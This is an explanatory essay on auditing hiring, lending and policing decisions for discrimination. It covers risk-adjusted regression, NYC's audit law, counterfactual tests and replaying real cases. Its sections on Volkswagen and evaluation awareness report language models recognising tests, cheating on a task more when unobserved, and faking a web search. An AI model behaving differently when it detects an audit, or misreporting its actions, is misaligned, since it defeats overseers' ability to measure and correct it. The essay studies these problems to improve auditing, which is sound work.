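Officers frisked 44% of the White people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. Controlling for everything on the form removed most of the gap, partly because the form included entries such as "furtive movements". Officers recorded these entries more often for some races than for others, but the entries were poor predictors of weapons, much like the diploma requirement in *Griggs* was a poor predictor of job performance. Adjusting for the risk of having a weapon made the gap slightly larger than the raw gap, because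 the White people stopped were, on average, more likely to have one. If officers had frisked people according to risk, they would have frisked White people most often.

The estimated risks are bound to be wrong to some extent. Officers see things that they don't write down, and nobody knows how many of the people they didn't frisk had weapons. The third step is therefore a sensitivity analysis, which measures how far errors in the risk estimates could change the result. Writing R̂ for the estimated risk and R for the true risk, the analysts assume that the average size of the error is no more than some amount ε:

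(1/n) Σ |R̂ᵢ − Rᵢ| ≤ ε

They then calculated the smallest and largest racial gaps consistent with that assumption. To find a plausible value of ε, they deleted 20 of the form's entries about the circumstances of the stop, re-estimated everyone's risk, and found that the estimates changed by 0.7 percentage points on average. That is a large error when only 1.7% of frisks turn up a weapon. Even with an error that large, the gap would be at least 7.5 percentage points for both Black and Hispanic pedestrians.

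This is strong evidence, but not proof, that much of the gap was unjustified. Nobody can check whether the officers' unrecorded information was more informative than the 20 deleted entries. The officers also filled in the forms after the stops, so some may have chosen entries that made a frisk look reasonable.

The method also has limits that would apply to other decisions. It needs an outcome that everyone agrees on. A weapon is easy to define, but a university admitting students cares about several things that are hard to measure. The method also gives one average gap per group, which can hide differences within the group. Officers frisked Hispanic pedestrians more often than Black pedestrians among people with a low risk, but less often among people with a high risk. Which group they treated more harshly therefore depends on how much weight each risk level gets, and Jung and colleagues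 don't think the law is settled on how to choose those weights.

Risk-adjusted regression should work better on a model than on police officers in one respect. Officers record only some of their reasons on the form, but if an institution stores every input its model received, an analyst can estimate risk from the same information the model had. Each person's race may be harder to find out, though, because many models don't take it as an input.

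### A hundred caseworkers and one model

The tests so far treat the police force or the bank as a single decision-maker, but many people make the decisions. A gap in the overall outcomes may come from all of them or only a few.

Suppose a benefits office has 100 caseworkers and randomly gives each of them 50 applications from group A and 50 from group B. They approve about half of all applications. Ninety caseworkers treat the two groups alike, but the other ten approve group B 20 percentage points less often than group A. Across the office, group B's approval rate is 2 points lower, since only a tenth of the caseworkers have the 20-point gap. With 5,000 applicants in each group, the standard error of the difference is 1 point, so z is about 2 and the gap is barely statistically significant.

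That calculation treats the office as applying one rule with some randomness. If the investigator wants to generalize from these hundred caseworkers to others like them, the differences between caseworkers add uncertainty. Chance gives each caseworker's measured gap a standard deviation of about 10 points, and the true gaps have a standard deviation of 6 points, so the combined standard deviation is √(10² + 6²) ≈ 11.7 points. The standard error of the average over 100 caseworkers is a tenth of that, or 1.17 points, so z falls to 1.7 and the gap is no longer significant.

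The investigator could test each caseworker separately. With 50 applicants from each group, the standard error is 10 points, so a gap must be nearly 20 points to be statistically significant. The ten biased caseworkers have true gaps of 20 points, but by chance about half will have observed gaps below the threshold, so the test flags about five of them. It also flags 5% of the 90 unbiased caseworkers, which is four or five people. About half of those false alarms would be gaps against group A. An investigator looking only for gaps against group B would therefore flag about five biased caseworkers and two unbiased ones, which is still a poor basis for accusing any one of them.

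With 200 applicants from each group, a 20-point gap gives a z of about 4, so the investigator could require a z of 3. That threshold would flag about eight of the ten biased caseworkers and usually nobody else. But collecting that many cases would take four times as long, and some caseworkers would leave or change their habits in the meantime.

Now suppose the office replaces the caseworkers with one model, which approves every kind of applicant from group B 2 points less often. The pooled gap is still 2 points, z is about 2, and group B loses 100 approvals out of 5,000 applications. But the gap now comes from one rule, so variation between caseworkers no longer lowers z to 1.7, and the investigator doesn't have to work out who is responsible.

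More data also helps more when a single rule makes the decisions. After 100,000 decisions by the model, z would be about 6.3. If the hundred caseworkers made 100,000 decisions between them, the z for caseworkers in general would rise only to about 3, because they would still differ from each other. This advantage lasts only while the model stays the same, so the investigator should sort decisions by model version, as with complaints.

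Although using one model makes it easier to establish that a gap exists, it makes it harder to show that the gap is unjustified. The office allocated applications to caseworkers at random, so, as with the Miami asylum judges, disagreement between caseworkers shows that somebody is wrong. If a 20-point gap were justified, the ninety who showed no gap would be making a mistake. The model's records contain no such comparison. Its 2-point gap might be a bias, or group B might include slightly fewer eligible people. To tell which, the investigator needs something like risk-adjusted regression and the data for it.

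The assumption that the model's gap is uniform also matters, because a 2-point average gap could come from a 20-point gap among a tenth of applicants, perhaps those with a career break. An investigator can at least sort the file by caseworker when caseworkers made the decisions, but has to guess which feature of the applications to sort by when a model made them.

### Large samples, pooled data and untested groups

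A model that serves many institutions produces far more data than a hundred caseworkers do, and in large samples even trivial gaps are statistically significant. Suppose a vendor's tool screens a million people from each of two groups and advances 50.0% of one and 49.8% of the other. The gap is highly significant (z = 2.8), but the impact ratio is 0.996. An investigator who reports only the z-test could make this sound like serious discrimination. It is better to report the gap with its margin of error, and to decide before looking at the data how large a gap would matter. In the benefits office, for example, given the margin of error, the model's true gap could be anywhere from almost zero to 4 points.

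Pooling data from several employers can also hide large gaps. Suppose two employers buy the same tool, and each has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants. At one, the tool advances 60% of the men and 40% of the women. At the other it does the reverse, which could happen if the jobs or settings differed. Each employer has an impact ratio of 0.67, below the 0.8 required by the four-fifths rule, but in the pooled data both sexes advance at a rate of 50% and the ratio is 1.

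Pooling can also create a false gap. Suppose one employer advances half of its male applicants and half of its female applicants, and another advances a tenth of each. If 800 men and 200 women apply to the first employer, and 200 men and 800 women apply to the second, the pooled selection rates are 42% for men and 18% for women, an impact ratio of 0.43. An analyst can avoid both errors by calculating the gap separately for each employer, or for each job, before combining the results.

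Testing more groups increases the chance of finding a real problem, but it also produces more false alarms. Suppose an auditor compares 14 groups of 50 applicants, and every applicant has a 50% chance of selection. By luck alone, the most successful group would typically have a selection rate of about 62% and the least successful about 38%, so the lowest impact ratio would be about 0.6. The impact ratio is especially prone to false alarms because it compares every group with whichever one happened to do best.

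A test can find gaps only between the groups it compares. A model that marks people down for time out of work may harm those who have been ill or have raised children, even if its results show no unusual differences by race. An audit may also miss a gap because it examines the wrong decision. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, includes a test of whether an agent asks for extra evidence about candidates from some groups more often than others. Current hiring audits don't check this because they count only who gets through.

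### New York City's mandatory audits

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require employers to commission and publish bias audits of commercial hiring software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers and employment agencies that use an automated tool to screen candidates or choose people for promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

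The audit consists of impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, such as 0.8, and doesn't require anything like risk-adjusted regression. The audit doesn't cover age, disability or pregnancy, and auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Gerchick and colleagues found that this often excluded Native Hawaiians, other Pacific Islanders and Native Americans.

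For tools that give candidates a score, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median. But employers rarely interview half of their applicants. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and half of each group score above the median, so the audit shows an impact ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100 and 70 of them are men, the selection rates are 7% for men and 3% for women, and the impact ratio for interviews is 0.43.

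Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for audits and had found 116, in 44 reports, by November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these involved race, alone or combined with sex. The 53% figure probably overstates how many tools have a problem, because an audit that compares many small groups will often produce a low ratio by chance. But employers may also be withholding their worst results.

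Missing information makes the reported ratios much less certain than they look. Applicants don't always state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits were missing one or both for some of the people whom the tool had assessed. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated what would happen if all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If a is the number of known applicants in the group, s is the number selected and x is the number of unknown applicants, the group's selection rate must lie between

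s/(a + x) and (s + x)/(a + x)

In the earlier example, the tool advanced 40 of 100 women. If there were also 50 applicants of unknown sex, and all of them were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 27% to 60%, depending on how many of them it advanced. With the men's rate still at 50%, the impact ratio could be as low as 0.53 or as high as 1.2. When Gerchick and colleagues made this kind of assumption, 70% of the impact ratios they examined could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, and when they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

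The law also allows auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can publish an audit containing little or none of its own data, and readers usually can't tell. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on HireVue tools, and some of the results seemed to be identical. Pooling gives the auditor a larger sample for measuring how the tool behaves on average, but employers set different pass marks and hire for different jobs, so the average may describe none of them. Auditors may also use artificial test data when there isn't enough real data. In one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which can't reveal anything about the tool.

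Most employers haven't published an audit. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a search of 267 employers that found 14 audit reports and 12 notices to candidates. The others may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule people. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this description, and outsiders can't easily check. *Null Compliance* is named for this situation, in which a missing audit could mean either that an employer is breaking the law or that the law doesn't apply.

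Researchers suspected that employers were publishing good audit results and withholding bad ones, according to Consumer Reports. This is plausible, because a company that publishes evidence of discrimination gives potential plaintiffs something to use in court, and its lawyers may consider a fine less risky than publishing. If so, the published audits are a biased sample, and the law gives employers a reason to hide the results that the public most needs to see.

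The city did little to correct this in the law's first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a December 2025 report by the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor. The comptroller called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. DCWP relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the test calls about hiring tools that the comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department.

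DCWP accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, ask companies to demonstrate their tools. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's note to clients from November, reports that the department has since gained a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner interested in algorithmic decisions. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Demonstrations and data analysis would address some of the weaknesses the comptroller found, but they wouldn't change what the law requires auditors to measure.

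Federal policy is moving in the other direction. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC is close to withdrawing decades-old guidelines meant to help employers avoid unintentional discrimination in hiring, apparently the ones that contain the four-fifths rule. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the commission also voted in July 2026 to propose ending the EEO-1 report, a form that companies with at least 100 employees have used since 1966 to report the sex, race and ethnicity of their workforce each year. The EEOC argues that the data are unnecessary for enforcing the law and a substantial burden on employers. Local Law 144 takes its demographic categories from the form, so if the requirement ends, the city may have to define its own. Employers would also have one less reason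 to collect the data needed to test outcomes by group.

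## Tracing a gap to its source by re-running the model

An outcome test can show that a bank approves fewer self-employed applicants than their chances of repaying would justify, but it can't show why. If forty loan officers made the decisions, an investigator can ask them for their reasons. Kleinberg and colleagues explain that the answers may be unreliable, because people accused of discrimination may lie and honest people often don't know what influenced them. In an eye-tracking study that the paper cites, hiring managers spent an average of six seconds on each résumé, which leaves them little to recall later.

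The strongest argument that concentration makes failures easier to detect is that an investigator can re-run a model on altered cases and examine how its developers built it, neither of which is possible with a loan officer. Reading the model's code doesn't help much, because the only way to find out what a complicated model will decide is usually to run it.

### The trainer and the screener

"The algorithm" in hiring or lending is usually two algorithms, a screener and a trainer. The screener uses an applicant's details to predict an outcome, such as the chance that the applicant will repay a loan. The trainer produces the screener from records of past applicants. Developers decide which records the trainer learns from, which outcome the screener predicts, and which facts about applicants it can use. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that the screener follows almost mechanically from those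 decisions, so an investigator should look for the source of a gap in them.

The choice of outcome, or objective, affects who gets hired. A police force that trains a screener to predict how many arrests an applicant will make will hire different recruits from one that trains it to predict rapport with the community. If an employer trains its screener to predict whom managers would have hired, rather than who did the job well, the screener learns any bias the managers had.

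The inputs can cause a gap even when the objective is sensible. Suppose an employer records which high school each applicant attended but not how well they did there. Minority students in the United States attend worse schools on average, and a screener given only the school can't pick out the strong students at weak ones. Adding grades would help those students, so in this case more information makes the screener fairer.

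The training data can mislead the trainer too. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a manager who feels threatened by very competent women and hires women only if they interview badly. The company's records include qualifications and later performance, but not interviews. The women hired this way will tend to do worse at the job than other equally qualified women would have, so the screener learns to underrate women.

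Finally, a gap may reflect a real difference between the groups. If one group had worse schools, its members may be less prepared for a job, so the gap may remain even when the employer measures everything correctly. Whether the employer should address that difference is a legal and moral question, but changing the screener's inputs won't remove it.

With the trainer and its data, an investigator can separate these explanations by experiment. Suppose a bank's model approves self-employed applicants 20 percentage points less often than salaried ones. The investigator retrains it several times, keeping each change when making the next, and measures the gap on the same set of applications:

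| Version of the model | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|
| As the bank built it | 20 points |
| Predicts default instead of late payment | 14 points |
| Also uses average income over two years instead of last month's income | 8 points |
| Also learns from another bank's loans to self-employed people | 5 points |

In this invented example, most of the gap comes from choices the bank could have made differently. The last 5 points might reflect a real difference in default rates, or something the investigator didn't think to change. The size of each step may also depend on the order in which the investigator made the changes.

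Retraining can also expose deliberate tampering. A developer might hide a penalty for women in the code, or put so little effort into training that the screener predicts badly for some groups. An outside expert can train a second screener with the same data, inputs and objective. If it predicts much better than the company's, the company needs to explain the difference.

The argument dates from 2019 and fits a screener that a bank trains on its own loans much better than a general-purpose language model. A language model's developer trains it on an enormous body of text, then trains it to give useful answers. This training need not involve predicting who will repay a loan, and an auditor can't afford to repeat it with different data. The bank may add only a page of instructions and a pass mark. The auditor can vary those and test the model as a screener, but usually can't trace a gap back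 to particular training records.

### The records an investigator needs

Tracing a gap this way is possible only if someone has kept the materials used to build the model, so Kleinberg and colleagues want a law requiring companies to keep them. In practice, companies would have to keep the training data, the objective, the inputs that developers considered, the training procedure and the finished screener. If people override the model, a record of each override would show which decisions were theirs.

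The paper warns that without adequate records, detection could become harder than it is today. A court can at least question a loan officer, but it cannot run a model that a company has replaced and deleted. Evidence can be lost this way without any intent to hide it. Search engines and online advertising systems may retrain constantly on new data, and their operators may not store enough to reconstruct how the system worked at a given moment. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that the law might have to require companies to store the inputs even for these systems.

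The EU's AI Act imposes a narrower duty. Under Article 12, high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring, credit scoring and welfare decisions, must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Developers and the organisations using the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. These requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for these uses.

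Six months may not be long enough for a rejected applicant to suspect discrimination and find a lawyer. The Act also says that logs should help people trace risks, notice substantial changes and monitor the system, but it doesn't list what a hiring or lending log must contain. To re-run a decision, an investigator needs the application exactly as the model received it, the instructions, the settings and the model version, so a log that gives only the time and result would be little use. The Act separately requires developers to keep technical documentation for ten years, including what they designed the system to optimise. This documentation covers some of what Kleinberg and colleagues ask for.

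### One ranking or many

Kleinberg and colleagues focused mainly on one institution's screening process. Hedden and Raghavan extend the argument to a whole market, in which companies hire in turn and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. If all the companies use one algorithm, its ranking directly determines who gets a job, but if they use different algorithms, the outcome depends on how the rankings interact.

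A small example from their paper shows that the interaction can matter. Two companies each want to hire one of three candidates, A, B and C. The first company ranks them A, B, C, and the second ranks them A, C, B. If the first company chooses first, it takes A and the second takes C, so B has no job. If the second company chooses first, it takes A and the first takes B, so C has no job. To explain why B is unemployed, an investigator would need to know both rankings and the order in which the companies hired. If both companies used the ranking A, B, C, then C would have no job whichever company chose first.

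With many algorithms, someone can end up without a job even though none of them ranked that person badly. If every company ranks a different candidate first and the same candidate second, the candidate ranked second gets no job.

Hedden and Raghavan say only that monoculture "might" make discrimination easier to detect, and their caution seems right. Their model leaves out interviews, and real companies using one vendor's ranking may set different pass marks. Tracing the outcome to a ranking also doesn't show that the ranking is unjustified. When companies use different algorithms, the disagreements between them may be what first makes an investigator suspicious. A single ranking helps later, when the investigator wants to know what to examine.

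### Counterfactual tests, step by step

An investigator who can't retrain a model can still run it on altered cases. In a counterfactual test, the investigator submits the same case with one feature changed to see whether the decision changes. For example, an investigator who suspects that the bank's model penalises people for being self-employed could resubmit a self-employed applicant's case with only the employment status changed.

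The first step is to resubmit some of the refused applications unchanged. If the model now approves many of them, the bank may have changed the model's version or settings, and further tests won't explain the original refusals. The repeat runs also show how often the model gives different decisions on the same application.

Next, the investigator copies each salaried applicant's application and makes the applicant self-employed in the copy. This means replacing the employer's payslips with tax returns that show the same income, and making the rest of the file consistent with self-employment, not just changing the word "salaried". The investigator then submits both versions in separate sessions and in random order, so that the model's answer to one can't affect its answer to the other.

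Suppose the investigator does this with 1,000 applications. The model approves both versions of 480 and refuses both versions of another 480. It approves only the salaried version of 30 and only the self-employed version of 10. The approval rates are therefore 51% and 49%, a gap of 2 percentage points. Only the 40 pairs with different results say anything about the gap. If employment status made no difference, each of those pairs would be equally likely to go either way, so

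z = (30 − 10) / √(30 + 10) ≈ 3.2

Chance alone would rarely produce such an uneven split. With two separate groups of 1,000 applicants and the same approval rates, z would be only 0.9, because the groups would also differ in income, debts and other factors. The benefits office in the previous section needed 10,000 applicants to reach a z of about 2 for a gap of the same size. Matched copies remove most of the variation that makes a small gap hard to detect in ordinary records.

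Once investigators find a gap, they can narrow down its cause. One set of copies might keep the payslips but change the job title, and another might keep the title but make the monthly income irregular. If only irregular income changes the decisions, the model is probably reacting to that, and the bank can consider whether it has a good reason to take irregular income into account. This would be harder with forty loan officers, who might each react to a different part of the file and would notice if they were shown the same application twenty times.

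### What it takes to test people

In correspondence studies, researchers run counterfactual tests on human recruiters by sending employers fictitious applications. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reports one of the largest of these studies, which tested 108 Fortune 500 companies.

The researchers looked for up to 125 entry-level vacancies at each company, each in a different US county. They sent every vacancy four pairs of applications, each pairing an applicant with a distinctively Black name with one who had a distinctively white name. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), which analyses the same experiment, reports that the first names were common among people born between 1974 and 1979. Half of the names were distinctively female. The researchers assigned education and work histories at random, then monitored the applicants' phone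 numbers and email addresses to see which applicants the employer contacted.

Researchers sent more than 83,000 applications, and employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. Applicants with Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back. With a sample this large, chance would typically produce a gap of only about 0.3 points, so the names almost certainly made a difference.

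Identifying the employers responsible is much harder. The researchers sent each company about 770 applications on average. If the applications were independent, chance alone would typically move a company's gap by about 3 percentage points, though sending them in matched pairs reduces this somewhat. Kline and colleagues used statistical methods that limit the expected share of accusations that are false to 5%, and identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants. These companies accounted for nearly 40% of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The study provides very little evidence about any individual recruiter, since the eight applications sent to a vacancy drew about two replies on average.

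The study also provides little evidence about the cause of the gap. *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States*, a summary of the study by the research network J-PAL, notes that the particular practices behind the gap remain unclear. Gaps varied little between the outside vendors that ran the companies' hiring websites, so Kline and colleagues think screening algorithms are an unlikely explanation. Companies that made their callbacks from a few central phone numbers had much smaller gaps than the others. That might mean that centralised hiring reduces discrimination, but companies with a central hiring department may also differ in other ways.

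Testing a model takes far less effort than testing companies. A 2026 hiring experiment by Bone and colleagues sent 121,600 queries to each model it tested, about one and a half times the number of applications in the study of 108 companies. A model replies in seconds, so an investigator who finds a gap can test an explanation for it the same day. Every query also adds evidence about the same decision-maker, whereas the 83,000 applications were spread across thousands of recruiters.

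Correspondence studies do have three advantages that an audit of a model often lacks. Researchers don't need the employer's permission, and they test the whole process, including whatever a recruiter does after reading the model's recommendation. Recruiters also don't know they are taking part, at least if the applications are convincing.

### Where counterfactual tests go wrong

A test on altered cases can mislead if the cases are unrealistic. If an investigator changes a man's application to a woman's but leaves in a mention of a fraternity, the model may react to the odd combination instead of the applicant's sex. If the investigator changes more details to make the application consistent, they can't tell which detail mattered. It helps to start from real applications and to show the altered ones to someone who reads applications for a living.

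Names have a similar problem, because a distinctively Black name may also suggest something about an applicant's age, religion or parents' income. If a model prefers Emily to a less common name, it may be reacting to class as well as race. An investigator can use many names from each group and check whether the results depend on a few of them. This won't separate race from everything associated with it, but for many purposes it may be enough to know that people lose interviews because of their name alone.

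Swapping names also misses rules that harm a group indirectly. Duke Power's diploma rule in *Griggs* would have passed a name test. An investigator could find the rule by changing the diploma instead, but would still need outcome data to show that it was unjustified.

The investigator must also test the system as it was set up when it made the decisions, and that setup may differ between a vendor's customers. Workday says its customers each configure its features. One employer might tell a language model to look for "recent experience", which would put people returning from parental leave at a disadvantage. A test of the vendor's standard settings could miss this. The investigator therefore needs each customer's instructions and pass mark, so concentrating decisions in one model saves less work than it was supposed to.

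Re-running the model can also mislead an investigator if the model has changed since the decision. If a bank refused someone in March and its supplier updated the model in April, a test in May might reveal nothing about the refusal. Suppliers don't always announce updates, and a model's name can stay the same when its behaviour changes. The investigator can resubmit the same old cases every week to look for changes, but can't recover an earlier version that nobody kept.

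Some investigators see only the final decision. Suppose a model scores applicants from 0 to 100, with a pass mark of 60, and takes 3 points off for a certain kind of name. An investigator who sees the scores would find a 3-point drop in nearly every pair, but one who sees only passes and failures would notice a difference only for applicants who would otherwise have scored at least 60 but less than 63. If 4% of applicants are in that range, 1,000 pairs would reveal 40 changed decisions, enough to detect the penalty. But a rejected applicant who tested only their own application would probably see no change and might wrongly conclude that names don't matter. An outsider may also be unable to submit 1,000 pairs, since vendors can limit access and sometimes fight it even in litigation.

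### Volkswagen and the laboratory test

So far we have assumed that a model makes the same decisions in an audit as in ordinary use. A similar assumption about Volkswagen's diesel cars was false.

Regulators used to test a car's emissions mainly in a laboratory, where the driven wheels turn on rollers and a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds. Volkswagen installed software that recognised this test. The US Environmental Protection Agency said in September 2015 that the software used readings such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, engine running time and air pressure. The software ran the pollution controls properly during the test but reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Regulators could have repeated the laboratory test on thousands of these cars without detecting the excess emissions.

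Researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions on real roads. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, hired engineers from West Virginia University to test three diesel cars in the United States. They fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them in cities, on highways and through hills. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times, although both had passed laboratory tests in California. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so diesel engines in general weren't to blame.

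The researchers published their results in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to fix them, but California's regulators found that emissions were still too high. In September 2015, the company admitted that it had used software to cheat, which was installed in about 11 million cars worldwide.

Because so many cars shared the software, laboratory tests were wrong about all of them in the same way, but road tests of just two cars led to the discovery of a fault in millions. The engineers needed a measurement from ordinary use to compare with the official one, but they didn't need to read the code.

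### How often models recognise tests

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to detect tests, but a language model may learn to recognise them without anybody intending it, because tests often look artificial. This ability is often called evaluation awareness. It could undermine a discrimination audit if, for instance, a hiring model noticed two résumés that were identical except for the names and took more care to treat them alike than it normally would. Caseworkers may also behave better in front of an inspector, but they won't all react in the same way, and a correspondence study can test them without their knowledge. If one model makes all the decisions, an audit that it recognises can be misleading about all of them.

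Recent models often recognise tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. This doesn't mean that the model was convinced each time.

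System cards, the documents in which developers publish test results for new models, use other definitions. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 gives a figure of 43%, according to cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for the earlier models Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. Anthropic examined each model's internal workings for signs that it was treating the situation as a test, and counted a transcript only if those signs were connected to a concrete choice the model made. The 43% figure is more worrying than it may seem beside AISI's 96%, because it measures recognition that appears to affect behaviour. cheema criticises the card for giving almost no information on how large the effect is, or whether it makes the model behave better or worse.

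Forkast reports that Apollo Research, a testing organisation, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for an earlier version of GPT-5.5. These figures count only what the models wrote, so GPT-5.6 Sol may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised just as many and written about them less.

### Does recognition change the result?

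A model can recognise a test and still behave normally. OpenAI says that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, but recent experiments have produced conflicting findings about when this happens and which way it shifts the results.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat by taking a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the figure fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. An auditor who relied on the runs with the extra line would have thought Fable 5.2 almost five times more honest than it was without it. But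 peralice calls the work very tentative, and chose this line because it had seemed the most telling in earlier experiments, so other wordings might have smaller effects.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a difference in the opposite direction. They compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in tests and in comparable real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for substantially improved its results if the description was correct and substantially worsened them if it was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose incorrectly. This suggests that a model may fail a test because it misunderstands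 what the tester wants.

These experiments used AI agents doing long tasks, so their results may not carry over to hiring or lending. Test recognition is mainly a concern for language models, because a simple scoring formula can't detect an audit unless someone programs it to cheat. An audit of a language model may therefore understate or exaggerate a problem. Unrepresentative answers are especially likely if the audit's instructions say "check whether this model is biased."

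### Replaying real cases

Building a test from real cases can make it less recognisable. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of OpenAI's models. They removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and had a new model write the next reply. Other models then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the researchers ran the same checks on real conversations to see whether the test had correctly predicted its behaviour.

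A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified complete transcripts to check whether replays looked like tests. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, depending on the test. It labelled only 5.12% of replays as tests, almost the same as the 5.38% for real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Some of the real conversations it mislabelled involved people informally testing ChatGPT or doing schoolwork.

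The result is encouraging for anyone auditing a model that makes decisions about people. A bank that has kept its applications could resubmit them exactly as they arrived, with the original instructions, and the model would have few clues that this was an audit. It is less clear whether the model would notice if the auditor changed an application. One altered name in a real file should be hard to notice, but a self-employed version of a salaried applicant, with invented tax returns, may be easier to spot. The auditor can check by mixing altered and unaltered applications and asking a separate copy of the model which were altered.

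Replays can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A replay of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it. Similarly, a replay could miss a lending model's errors if they affect only applicants with some unusual combination of circumstances, especially if the bank has few such applicants on file. Old cases may also become unrepresentative when a new product or an economic crisis changes who applies.

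Re-running a decision is also harder when the model used outside tools, such as a web search or a credit database, whose contents have since changed. Differences between the replay and the real system can cause large errors. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator, while acting as if it had done a search, 1.7 times per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They attribute most of their largest errors to such differences, and suspect that the main cause was a technical mismatch they have since corrected. In a later experiment with coding agents, they used another model to simulate the tools' responses. When the simulator had access to the original conversation, past tool results and the right version of the code, a model asked to pick the real transcript chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the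 50% expected from guessing.

Outsiders have the most trouble because the company holds the logs. The researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were typically off by a factor of about 2.4, compared with about 1.8 for OpenAI's recent data. That accuracy is useful for general chat, but no comparable public collection would represent a particular bank's applicants. Even OpenAI's ChatGPT data excluded business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, software that connects to its models directly, and conversations with attached files. An employer's use of a model to read résumés would probably fall into at least one of those categories.

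An investigator without logs can still do what the West Virginia engineers did and compare tests with ordinary use. The investigator could send fictitious applications through an employer's normal website, where the model would assess them under its real instructions and alongside real applicants. If a vendor's audit finds no difference between two groups of names but applications through the website show a gap of 5 percentage points, the cause could be the employer's settings, a recruiter's decisions or the model behaving differently when it detects an audit. Finding out which would require the employer's records.

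## Checking decisions against what turned out to be true

Re-running a bank's model can show that it marks applicants down for being self-employed, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. To learn that, an investigator needs ground truth, the correct answer to compare a decision with. For a loan, this is whether the borrower repays, and for bail, it is whether the defendant returns to court and commits no crime while released.

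Much of the ground truth is never recorded. A bank finds out whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it grants the loan. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term "selective labels" for outcomes that exist only for some decisions. In the New York police stops, Jung and colleagues likewise knew who was carrying a weapon only among the people officers had frisked.

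Missing outcomes hide wrongful refusals more than wrongful approvals. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes consulting for a company that wanted a model to help with small loans. When a loan officer had approved an application that the model would have refused, the company could check whether the borrower had defaulted. When the officer had refused an application that the model would have approved, there was no loan and so no outcome to check. The company could therefore tell whether the model was right to be stricter than its staff, but not whether it was right to be more lenient. The lender bears most of the loss from a default, but the wrongful refusals it can't detect mostly harm applicants.

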